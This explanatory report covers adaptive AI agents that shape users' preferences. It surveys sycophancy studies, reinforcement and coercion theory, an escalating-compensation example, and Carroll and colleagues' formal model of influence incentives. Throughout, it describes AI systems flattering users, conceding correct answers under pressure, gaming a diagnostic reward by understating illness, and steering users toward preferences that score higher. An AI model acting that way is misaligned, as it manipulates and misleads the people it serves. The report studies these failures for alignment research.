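# How Adaptive Agents That Shape Human Preferences Can Reinforce Undesired Behaviour

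## The agent, the person and the signal between them

An adaptive agent is a system, such as a video feed, tutoring program or chat assistant, that changes its behaviour in response to what a person does. People also pick up tastes, beliefs and habits from the things they use, so an agent that adapts to them is partly adapting to its own influence. Researchers in recommender systems, AI alignment and human–computer interaction study this feedback loop, especially when developers score the agent by the person's reaction. Such an agent can raise its score by serving the person better, but also by changing the person so that the same service, or a worse one, pleases them more.

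*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than steadily encouraging her to keep up healthy habits, so the assistant soothes her. Alice stops worrying, settles into a routine of unhealthy food, and is truly satisfied with the assistant's help, though the Alice who first asked for it might be horrified by the result.

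The example contains a loop with four parts:

1. The agent acts: it sends a reassuring reply.
2. The person changes: Alice worries less and cares less about her diet.
3. An approval signal records her reaction. It may be a rating, a return visit or the fact that she took the advice.
4. The agent adjusts: reassuring replies become more likely, and one of them is the next action.

If Alice did not change, this would be ordinary product improvement, in which a system learns what people like and supplies it. The problem arises because the person changes too. Carroll and colleagues use the term *cognitive state* for everything in a person that affects how they judge the agent's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

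In machine learning, a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A chat assistant's policy maps all the text in front of the model to the next reply. It is stored in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than written down as a rule. A *reward* is a score that developers attach to an action during training. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rating combines signals such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The last of these is an approval signal, and it creates an *influence incentive* wherever the agent would score higher by changing someone's cognitive state than by leaving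 it alone.

### Three speeds of adaptation

An assistant can adapt to Alice within one conversation, through stored notes about her, or through retraining on the reactions of many users. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where the information is held: the current prompt, records outside the model that the software inserts into later prompts, and the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use. Adaptation within a conversation or through stored notes therefore changes the policy's input but not the policy itself. The system doesn't compute a reward while Alice is typing, and the assistant follows her cues only because earlier training made it likely to do so.

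**Within a conversation**, the agent can respond to an objection that Alice raised a few seconds ago. At this speed, the conversation can escalate in a single sitting, before any reviewer could have looked at it. For example, the agent treats Alice's tentative guess as an accepted premise, she builds on it, and after twenty exchanges the conversation is far from where it began. The agent's side of the drift disappears when the conversation ends, but Alice's may persist.

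**Through memory**, a mistake can carry over into later conversations. Assistants increasingly store information about a user as plain text and insert it at the start of later conversations, according to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when such memories do harm. This lets a vegetarian get vegetarian recipes without having to ask. But suppose the file on Alice contains the mistaken note "finds talk of health stressful". Later replies avoid the subject, so Alice has no occasion to raise it and nothing enters the record to contradict the note. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) find the same feedback loop in robots that adapt to individuals. The robot treats a person according to its model of them, the person responds to the treatment, and the response confirms the model. The system's own metrics won't reveal the problem, because its predictions about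 the person keep improving.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how memory changes an agent's replies. They had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each, then compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without that history. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a person regardless of the merits, by whether the advice pointed to any wrongdoing by the user. Adding a memory profile of the user raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the raw conversation history raised sycophancy by 25%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory need not have this effect. The comparison covers only the agent's replies, not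 how they affected anyone.

**Retraining** a model on feedback from some users also changes how it behaves with people who gave none. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of its reward signals. The model became noticeably more sycophantic for everyone who used it, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company thinks the user feedback, combined with other changes in the update, probably amplified the shift.

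Changes at these different speeds also differ in how easily they can be undone. *RADE* (2026), a proposed design for safer assistants, points out that a developer can correct or delete a stored note without retraining. Restoring older weights is a bigger operation, which took OpenAI around 24 hours. Neither repair can replace the other, because failures can accumulate through context and memory while the weights stay as they were when the model passed its safety tests, as *Context Scaling* (2026) notes. But a developer cannot restore Alice to an earlier state. Andriella and colleagues expect the effects of short encounters to be easier to reverse than those of long ones, which have time to become entrenched, but they add that even a brief encounter can have serious consequences.

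### What a rating leaves out

Alice might give the reassuring reply a thumbs-up for several reasons. She may no longer want to eat well, which is a change of *preference*. She may want to as much as ever but now think fast food does her no harm, which is a change of *belief*. She may have formed no view about the food but *trust* the assistant, meaning that she expects it to help her reach her goal in a situation where she is uncertain and stands to lose if it is wrong. She may also just have liked the tone. The thumbs-up is *behaviour*, the only thing here that the software can record, and it looks the same in all these cases. It would also look the same if the assistant had given her excellent advice, so a developer who sees only the thumbs-up cannot tell whether the assistant helped Alice or changed what she wants, believes or trusts.

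Clicks are also ambiguous, and collecting more of them does not solve the problem. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, observe that when someone keeps choosing the same thing, the choice may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. Conversations contain more information than clicks, but they still leave a lot hidden. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users over months, starts from the problem that natural conversations don't reveal a user's underlying preferences, so nobody knows when or why a preference changed. Continued use is also a poor guide to whether trust is warranted, because people can rely heavily on a system they have no good reason to trust. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, recall an older distinction from automation research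 between misuse, where people rely on a system beyond its competence, and disuse, where they reject one that would have helped.

Feedback still has value despite these problems. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats users' corrections and revision requests as noisy observations that still point in a useful direction, and bases a personalisation method on them. The timing of feedback also matters, because a rating given seconds after a reply can't capture how the reply affects someone over a month. OpenAI's first statement about the GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

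### Loops that run away and loops that settle

The worry predates chat assistants. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a system that shows a user items, observes the clicks and updates its predictions. Recommender research had traditionally concentrated on those updates, but the paper also models how the user's interest in an item may shift after each encounter. In the paper's terms, an interest *degenerates* if it drifts arbitrarily far from where it started.

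In the simplest version the system shows one item over and over. Write μₜ for the user's interest at round t, positive for liking and negative for dislike. Then

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where b is a constant push and k sets how strongly the present interest feeds its own change. At the value −b/k the interest stays put. The two examples below both have that resting point at 2, and in both the user starts slightly above it, at 3.

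*Self-reinforcing* (k = 0.5, b = −1): the next value is 1.5 times the present one, minus 1.
3 → 3.5 → 4.25 → 5.38 → 7.06

*Self-correcting* (k = −0.5, b = 1): the next value is half the present one, plus 1.
3 → 2.5 → 2.25 → 2.13 → 2.06

In the self-reinforcing case, the distance from the resting point grows by half each round, and in the self-correcting case it halves. If the self-reinforcing user starts at 1 instead of 3, the sequence runs 1, 0.5, −0.25, −1.38 and continues into ever stronger dislike, so a small initial difference determines the direction. For any k above 0, the interest moves ever further from the resting point. It settles there for any k between −2 and 0, and below −2 it swings back and forth ever more widely. Engineers call a self-reinforcing loop positive feedback, whether its effects are good or bad. The term covers both a child who reads more because reading has become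 easier and Alice, whose relief makes her more likely to come back. Psychologists would call Alice's case negative reinforcement, since the reward is the removal of something unpleasant.

Because the item never varies in this version, k describes the user, not the system. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether an interest degenerates, while the recommender can speed up or slow down the process. They then simulated a user and a system that showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of the five recommendation methods quickly narrowed both what they showed and what the user liked most to the same five items. Random recommendation pushed the user's interests to extremes most slowly. A method with exact knowledge of the user's current interests did so faster than methods that had to learn from clicks, so in this model, better prediction of what a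 person wants makes the problem worse.

It is unclear how far this applies to real people. The simulated users drifted because the researchers built them to. Jiang and colleagues review conflicting field evidence. One analysis of film recommendations found that users' choices narrowed over time, but several studies of online news found evidence against the effect, and a study of Facebook found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent, whereas many recommenders work by inferring one person's tastes from other people's.

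Li and colleagues argue in a position paper that conversational assistants may tighten the loop, though they present this as a design hypothesis, not a measured effect. A feed mostly ranks what already exists, while an assistant composes each message in response to what the person has just said, which often includes an explanation of why the last message failed. With memory switched on, this continues across sessions. Fabes and colleagues make a related point that a user at interaction 500 faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one they met at interaction 10, and that their own behaviour helped to create it. There is little direct evidence on the full cycle. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the research, found only seven works in which the human and the system truly adapted to each other, and almost nothing that measured the whole loop over time.

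### Undesired by whose standard

Alice ends up content, and her later self would judge that nothing went wrong. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best as judged from every cognitive state the person could come to have, and they show that the mathematics may not settle whose judgement counts. With the same numbers but a different story, the same influence can look welcome, so the standard for judging it has to come from outside the mathematics.

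This report calls behaviour undesired if the person, adequately informed and reflecting on it, would not endorse it, or if it harms them or others. This definition applies to both the agent's behaviour and the person's. Andriella and colleagues use a similar standard, based on the user's reflective interests. The definition includes harm to others because a user can be delighted with help that injures somebody else, and Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

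This standard doesn't condemn all influence. People go to tutors and advisers in order to change. If Alice's doctor had told her that her fears were exaggerated, she might, on reflection, be glad that the assistant calmed her down, and the same reply would then be fine. The standard's weakness is that Alice has to reflect with the cognitive state the agent has been shaping, so it depends heavily on what "adequately informed" means.

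The standard also doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. During training the model produces varied replies, and those that earn better ratings become more frequent. This happens whether a reply earns its rating by dulling Alice's concern or by giving her a good recipe, and it requires no plan or understanding of her psychology. One of the recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated kept only two counts for each item, one of clicks and one of the times the user ignored it, and it still narrowed the user's interests to five. Li and colleagues make the same point about companies, whose ranking systems and engagement targets can shape harmful patterns without anyone intending the outcome. Looking for a motive in the model or its builders is therefore a poor way to find out whether the loop is running.

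## Reinforcement in both directions

The loop can run without anyone intending it because reinforcement doesn't require intent. In the psychology of learning, a consequence *reinforces* a behaviour if it makes it more likely in future, and *punishes* it if it makes it less likely. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to whether the consequence adds or removes something.

| | Something is added | Something is taken away |
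|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour becomes more likely** | *Positive reinforcement:* Alice asks for a recipe, gets a good one, and asks for recipes more often | *Negative reinforcement:* Alice asks whether a symptom is serious, her worry lifts, and she asks more often |
| **Behaviour becomes less likely** | *Positive punishment:* Alice admits to skipping the gym, gets a lecture, and stops mentioning the gym | *Negative punishment:* Alice swears at the assistant, it ends the chat, and she swears less |

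Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, as when a driver buckles up to silence the alarm. People often wrongly use the term to mean punishment or the strengthening of a bad habit. Either kind of reinforcement can strengthen good or bad habits. Clinical writers also confuse the two kinds of reinforcement. *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory* describes parents who give in to a child as "positively reinforced by decrease of distress", although a decrease in distress is negative reinforcement (top right of the table).

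If users rate flattery highly and training then makes it more frequent, the ratings have reinforced the flattery, whether or not flattery is bad. "Negative reinforcement" describes the effect of relief on Alice's behaviour, while "self-reinforcing" describes the whole cycle rather than any one consequence in it. Distinguishing positive from negative reinforcement is of little use for the agent, because a training algorithm receives only a number, so it is enough to ask whether training made a behaviour more or less likely.

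### Coercion theory

The psychologist Gerald Patterson used negative reinforcement to explain how families get stuck in escalating fights. His coercion theory describes exchanges like this one:

1. A father tells his son to switch off a game and scolds him when he doesn't.
2. The son shouts. The father insists, and the son shouts louder.
3. The father gives up and leaves the room.
4. The scolding stops, and so does the shouting.

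The son's shouting made his father stop scolding him and retreat, and the son then stopped shouting. Relief strengthens both behaviours, so next time the son is quicker to shout and the father is quicker to leave. If the father holds out for ten minutes before he retreats, his son learns that shouting for ten minutes works when two minutes did not.

*Parental Self-Efficacy and Child Externalizing and Internalizing Problems during Wartime* distinguishes submission, in which parents give way to avoid conflict or stress, from power struggles, in which both sides try to assert control. In Patterson's account, both can escalate the conflict, so fighting back does not solve the problem.

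The effect of giving in also depends on which behaviour it rewards. *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* sets out the hypothesis that violence is associated with how strongly a partner's backing down rewards hostile escalation relative to calmer behaviour. Someone who backs down only in the face of shouting teaches the other person that shouting works, while someone who backs down at any objection teaches them little about hostility in particular.

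The evidence supports influence in both directions between parents and children, though not in every study. According to *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior*, ineffective discipline is associated with more aggression in children, and children's aggression predicts how controlling they find their parents. But one study of adolescent girls found that the daughters' behaviour affected their perceptions of their parents' support and control, and not the reverse.

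### When the user objects

Suppose Alice asks whether switching from cola to orange juice will cut her sugar intake, and the assistant correctly tells her that juice has nearly as much. She says that's wrong, and the assistant repeats the point more gently. When she says she is tired of lectures, it replies that she's right, juice is natural and she should enjoy it. Alice stops objecting. Because objecting got rid of an unwelcome answer, she is more likely to do it again. If the assistant learns from her reactions, it also becomes more likely to concede, because conceding ended her objections.

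Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, measured how often models make that concession. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers with rebuttals ranging from flat contradiction to a fabricated citation. They found what they called sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from wrong to right. Changes from right to wrong made up 14.66% of all samples. The share of correct answers that models gave up was higher, because the total includes questions they had first got wrong. Rebuttals with citations produced the highest rate of right-to-wrong changes, so a user who was wrong was most likely to get a concession by escalating, like the son in Patterson's account.

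Results from later studies vary widely, partly because the models differ. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models once in each of 2,310 scenarios. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but the share of claims they abandoned ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The study did not record whether the claims were true. A third of replies contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its claim. In such cases, objecting would have worked for a user who wanted an apology but not for one who wanted a different answer.

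In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and false counter-claims changed 15–34%. Pushback can also help when the model is wrong, but in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), it led two models to switch to a wrong answer in 42–43% of cases where they had been right, and to the right answer in only 12–14% of cases where they had been wrong. Some of that gap is expected, since a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones.

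Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models through scenes with four turns of escalating pressure, such as one in which a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54. More capable and more recent models gave way less often (a rank correlation of −0.64 to −0.69 with a public capability index). Models that resisted false claims could still give way to complaints about their tone. In one scene, a nursing student plans to drop out in her last semester to run an online shop, and after two warnings asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" Every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model tested then apologised for having warned her. Parikh counts this as giving way but concedes that a reasonable person might do the same.

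*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in longer conversations with a simulated user who adapted to each reply. On average, the models yielded to pressure without new evidence in 33% of the scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. These scenarios were selected to be hard. The researchers drafted each one twice and, if another model failed only one version, kept that version. Every model updated whenever the user produced valid evidence. In Patterson's terms, evidence was reinforced more reliably than pressure. But a user who is wrong usually has no good evidence, so only pressure can work for them.

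Grading errors can inflate all these figures. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the SycEval test on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One automatic grader flagged 93 changed answers, while another flagged only 40 in the same text. The researchers read the 20 of those 40 that their whole-conversation grader had cleared. In 11, the model had kept a correct answer that the second grader misread, and in the other nine it had corrected a mistake. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found a different error. A model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends, and the grader would record that it had abandoned its answer. Between 50% and 99% of "abandonment" verdicts came from replies of this kind, though correcting them did not change the count of outright reversals.

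It is reasonable to predict from learning theory that winning an argument with an assistant makes people argue more, but none of these tests measures how the assistant affects users. The objections come from fixed scripts or another model, so no person is there to learn from a concession. In Parikh's nursing scene, for example, the user's last message is angry even if the model has just apologised.

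### What changes on the agent's side

The father in Patterson's example changes because of what happened to him. Alice's assistant has the same weights after the argument as before, and nothing in its design requires it to feel discomfort that conceding could relieve. But the reinforcement loop can run even if only one side learns. People will learn to kick a vending machine that drops a can when kicked, even though the machine learns nothing. Similarly, Alice may object more and more while the assistant's tendency to concede stays constant.

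Within a conversation, the transcript can make that tendency grow, because after one concession it includes an example of the assistant yielding when Alice complains. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their grader cited came after the first reply. That result fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the effect of pressure builds up over the conversation. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to apply the same pressure in two conversations, only one of which contained an earlier concession.

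A stored note could carry the change into later conversations. If Alice's file includes "dislikes being corrected" after an argument, the agent starts her next chat with that information. Jain and colleagues found that memory can increase sycophancy, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of arguments the user won.

Retraining pools Alice's ratings with those of many other people. What such ratings teach a model is a separate matter, but they don't seem to be where conceding begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used a version of the SycEval test that counts only changes from right to wrong:

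| Stage of training | Rate of right-to-wrong changes |
|---|---|
| Predicting text only | 59–78% |
| After imitating example conversations | 51–61% |
| Finished model | 43–68% |

So the models were giving up correct answers before any developer had trained them on human preferences. Across this and two other tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, larger models may behave differently, and the text-only versions often produced malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out. Larger models that had already been trained on human preferences also wrote many of the example conversations, so approval may have had an indirect influence.

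A model's tendency to concede also depends on its instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt, text the developer places before the conversation, that told the models to prioritise accuracy. Without retraining, yielding to pressure fell from 33% to 5%. But in separate scenarios about emotional support, the share of conversations in which the models failed to acknowledge what the user had told them rose from 5% to 20%. As with power struggles, though in a milder form, an agent can stop giving in and still handle the person badly.

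### When the user wants reassurance

Relief can shape Alice's behaviour even when she isn't arguing. Suppose she notices her heart fluttering at night and asks the assistant whether it is dangerous. The assistant correctly tells her that brief flutters are usually harmless and explains which symptoms would need urgent care. Her anxiety drops, which reinforces asking. An hour later she wonders whether she described the flutter properly, and asks again.

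Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety call this pattern reassurance-seeking. Each answer brings brief relief but keeps the person from learning that the anxiety would have faded without it. In exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients therefore practise facing a worry without checking or asking. Relatives' behaviour is reinforced too, because reassuring the patient stops the questions for a while, so therapists often ask them to stop giving answers.

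Chatbots plausibly fit this pattern, without some of the limits that usually interrupt it. Relatives get tired or irritated, or go to bed, while an assistant can keep answering kindly at any hour, however often it is asked. But this is an inference from how reassurance works between people, and doesn't show that chatbots make anyone's anxiety worse. Heavy use by anxious people wouldn't show it either, since they tend to ask everyone for more reassurance. Better evidence would come from following people over time and comparing those whose assistant kept answering repeated questions with those whose assistant responded to them differently.

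Unlike the argument about juice, this loop can run on entirely accurate answers, so tests for sycophancy are likely to miss it. Pulipaka and colleagues score models on whether their judgements follow the evidence and whether they acknowledge the user's feelings. A warm, correct reply to Alice's fortieth question would pass on both counts. (If the assistant instead kept agreeing with a false belief, the danger would be closer to what researchers call a delusional spiral.)

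The first answer gives Alice information, but if she asks the same question a fortieth time with no new facts, the answer gives her only relief. A later answer would still be informative if she had a new symptom, which might be an emergency. Otherwise, the assistant could acknowledge that the night has been frightening, point out that she has asked this before, and decline to go through it again. It has to know about the earlier questions to do that, so memory might help here, although it can make arguments worse.

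### Escalating compensation

In the cases so far, the agent gives the person what they are pushing for. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, describe what they call an escalating compensation loop, in which the agent counteracts the person instead. Their example is a doctor who works with an AI diagnostic system and would like to perform more interesting surgery, so she judges patients to be sicker than they are. The system's reward depends on whether the final diagnosis is accurate. Since the doctor adjusts its reports upwards, it scores best by understating how sick the patient is. The doctor then sees that she is falling short of her goal and adjusts further, and the system learns to understate even more.

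A hypothetical example shows how this reinforcement can keep escalating. Suppose the patient's true severity is 5 out of 10, the doctor wants the record to show 7, and each side fully offsets the other's last adjustment.

| System reports | Doctor adds | Record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |

The system's next report would have to be −1. The record only alternates between 5 and 7, but the reports become useless to anyone who takes them at face value.

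Weaker reactions settle down. Let the system subtract a share *p* of what the doctor last added, and let the doctor add 2 plus a share *q* of what the system subtracted. If *d* is the doctor's addition, then

dₜ₊₁ = 2 + pq·dₜ

When *p* and *q* are both one half, her additions go from 2 to 2.5 to 2.63 and level off at about 2.67. When both are 1, as in the table, her additions grow by 2 every round. The equation has the same form as the one for a user's drifting interest, with *pq* in place of 1 + *k*. If both shares are positive, the additions level off when *pq* is below 1 and keep growing otherwise.

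Swaminathan and Danks offer this as a conceptual argument and have no data on how often it happens. Escalation also requires more of the agent than a concession does, because the system has to keep learning from its results with this particular doctor, either through retraining or from a record of her past adjustments included in its input. A model with fixed weights and no such record would go on reporting 5. The escalation may also end abruptly if the doctor discovers what the system is doing, since she may stop trusting it or learn to game it.

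Rewarding the system for meeting the doctor's goal would remove its reason to compensate, but her patients would then undergo operations they don't need.

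## When an agent gains by changing what a person wants

The doctor who exaggerated her patients' illnesses wanted the same thing throughout, and the diagnostic system worked against her. If a person's wants can change, an agent can also raise its score by making the person easier to please. Whether this works depends on whether the person's earlier or later preferences determine the score, because Alice may rate the same reply very differently before she meets her assistant and a year later.

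### A decision process in which wants can change

Researchers often use a *Markov decision process* to model an agent that acts repeatedly. The model specifies the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*, H. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot describe a user whose preferences change.

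Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could come to have, each written θ
- A, the agent's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world s and person θ into world s′ and person θ′
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

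One action can change both the world and the person. Ordering a pizza changes what is in Alice's kitchen and perhaps also what she feels like eating next week. In each cognitive state, a person also has an opinion about every step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, Alice at breakfast can have a firm view about what the assistant should do when she asks for pizza at midnight.

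A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of Rθ over all H steps. If no policy is optimal for every θ, the process is normatively ambiguous, and "the best policy" is undefined until somebody decides which θ's scores count.

Carroll and colleagues argue that including a person's cognitive state in a single reward function doesn't settle which of the person's preferences should count. If the function scores each step by the state the person is in at the time, it already uses their preferences at that moment as the standard. If it uses some other rule, somebody still has to choose that rule.

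### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob** | −100 | +10 |
| **Influenced Bob** | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from the appendix, where Carroll and colleagues describe a mathematically identical case. Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

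Now suppose the developers score each step by Bob's reaction at the time, as a feed does when it counts clicks. Natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores each later one at +100. Over H steps, always showing the material earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Steps (H) | Always show | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
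| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the system incurs the penalty for natural Bob's objection only once. One table in the appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon, but these payoffs contradict that, since a single exposure carries a penalty of 100.

The fact that 800 is more than 100 shows that Bob is better off only if it makes sense to add up the scores of two selves with opposite views as if they were on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that natural Bob could protect himself by reporting −1,000 instead of −100. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to win again, and the contest would never end.

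The paper also describes a case in which the two selves agree and the agent still overrides them. At first the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate the two at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, while influencing them for nine steps and stopping on the tenth scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Scoring by present reactions can therefore favour an action that the person would reject at every point, because it moves them into a state where they rate everything higher. This is a stronger objection than Bob's case, where one self welcomes the result.

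Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's cognitive state develops with how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing. A scoring rule creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes that development. The definition includes side effects, so the change itself need not earn the reward. Its weak point is the baseline, because "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for a system such as a news feed, which always shows something. In their news example, they had to choose a default, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

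A more general proof covers a simple class of models in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best the agent could achieve without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually exceeds any one-off loss in score.

### Scoring by the person's initial state

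An obvious remedy is to ask natural Bob what he wants before the system has shown him anything, and to score every step by his answer. The total changes from Σ Rθₜ, which uses the person's state at each step t, to Σ Rθ₀, which uses only their state at the start. Ten exposures would now score −1,000, so the system would leave Bob alone. Developers can build an assistant this way by learning a model of what someone wants and then training the agent to satisfy that fixed model.

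But if Bob is already a believer when the developers ask, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in, since his new wishes don't affect the score. Asking again at intervals may not prevent this lock-in, because a locked-in Bob will give the same answer each time.

Carroll and colleagues use a cooking game to show that the two scoring rules can give an agent opposite incentives. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup requires three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. At first the person enjoys only delivering plates, but doing either task makes them enjoy that task more.

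- Scored by current enjoyment, the robot gains by blocking the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. Someone who loves onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one.
- Scored by initial enjoyment, the robot gains by blocking the onions, so that the person never acquires a taste for them.

Scoring by the initial state can also drive a person away from that state. In the *writer's curse*, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although as a poet he wants to stop and scores each step at −10.

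In a deliberately artificial example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant does best by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, exactly as he originally wanted, but he rates the outcome at −5 because he is now anxious and still misses his target.

### Eight notions of alignment

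Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious, unless otherwise noted.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person's at each step | Converting Bob, given three steps; it leaves Derek alone | It rewards moving people into states where they give higher scores |
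| **Final reward** | The person's at the end, judging every step | Converting Bob, even in one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| **Initial reward** | The person's at the start | Pushing Derek into poetry; it leaves Bob alone | Lock-in, and misery in pursuit of an old goal |
| **Natural shifts reward** | That of the person they would have become without the agent | Pushing Derek into poetry; it leaves Bob alone | It gives up on helping people develop beyond where they were heading, and can still reward influence |
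| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person's at each step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Only help that leaves the person's development unchanged | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |
| **Myopic reward** | The person's now, for one step only | Pushing Derek into poetry, and keeping Bob a believer if he already is one | It ignores later harm and makes the agent less capable |
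| **Privileged reward** | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Whatever satisfies that state | Somebody has to choose the state, and the agent may still push the person out of it |
| **ParetoUD** | That of every state the person could reach | Only policies that no self rates below inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

Under final reward, the optimal policy encourages Derek to write until the last step and then stops encouraging him. This returns him to the ambitious state in time to score the result, so he approves of poetry he disliked while writing it.

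Some of these rules resemble existing practice. Feeds trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare the standard training of chat models on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when they may already have been flattered or misled by it. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, for example that the agent can tell which cognitive state someone is in. In practice, training mixes the judgements of many people in many states, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that such an accidental mixture would strike the right balance.

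Privileged reward is attractive because people often think one self is the better judge. In Bob's case, that seems to be natural Bob, but a mathematically identical case in the appendix suggests the opposite. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana wants the nudges even for times when she is tired. Her scores match Bob's exactly, so any rule based only on the scores must either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone. Whether to nudge Diana is still debatable, since tired Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

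Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have "true" preferences, free of mood and bias, that developers could try to discover instead. Even if such preferences exist, finding them would require either a correct model of every human bias or a person in ideal conditions for judgement, and researchers have neither.

ParetoUD avoids choosing between the selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

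EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EUθ(π) is the expected total that a person in state θ would give to policy π. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

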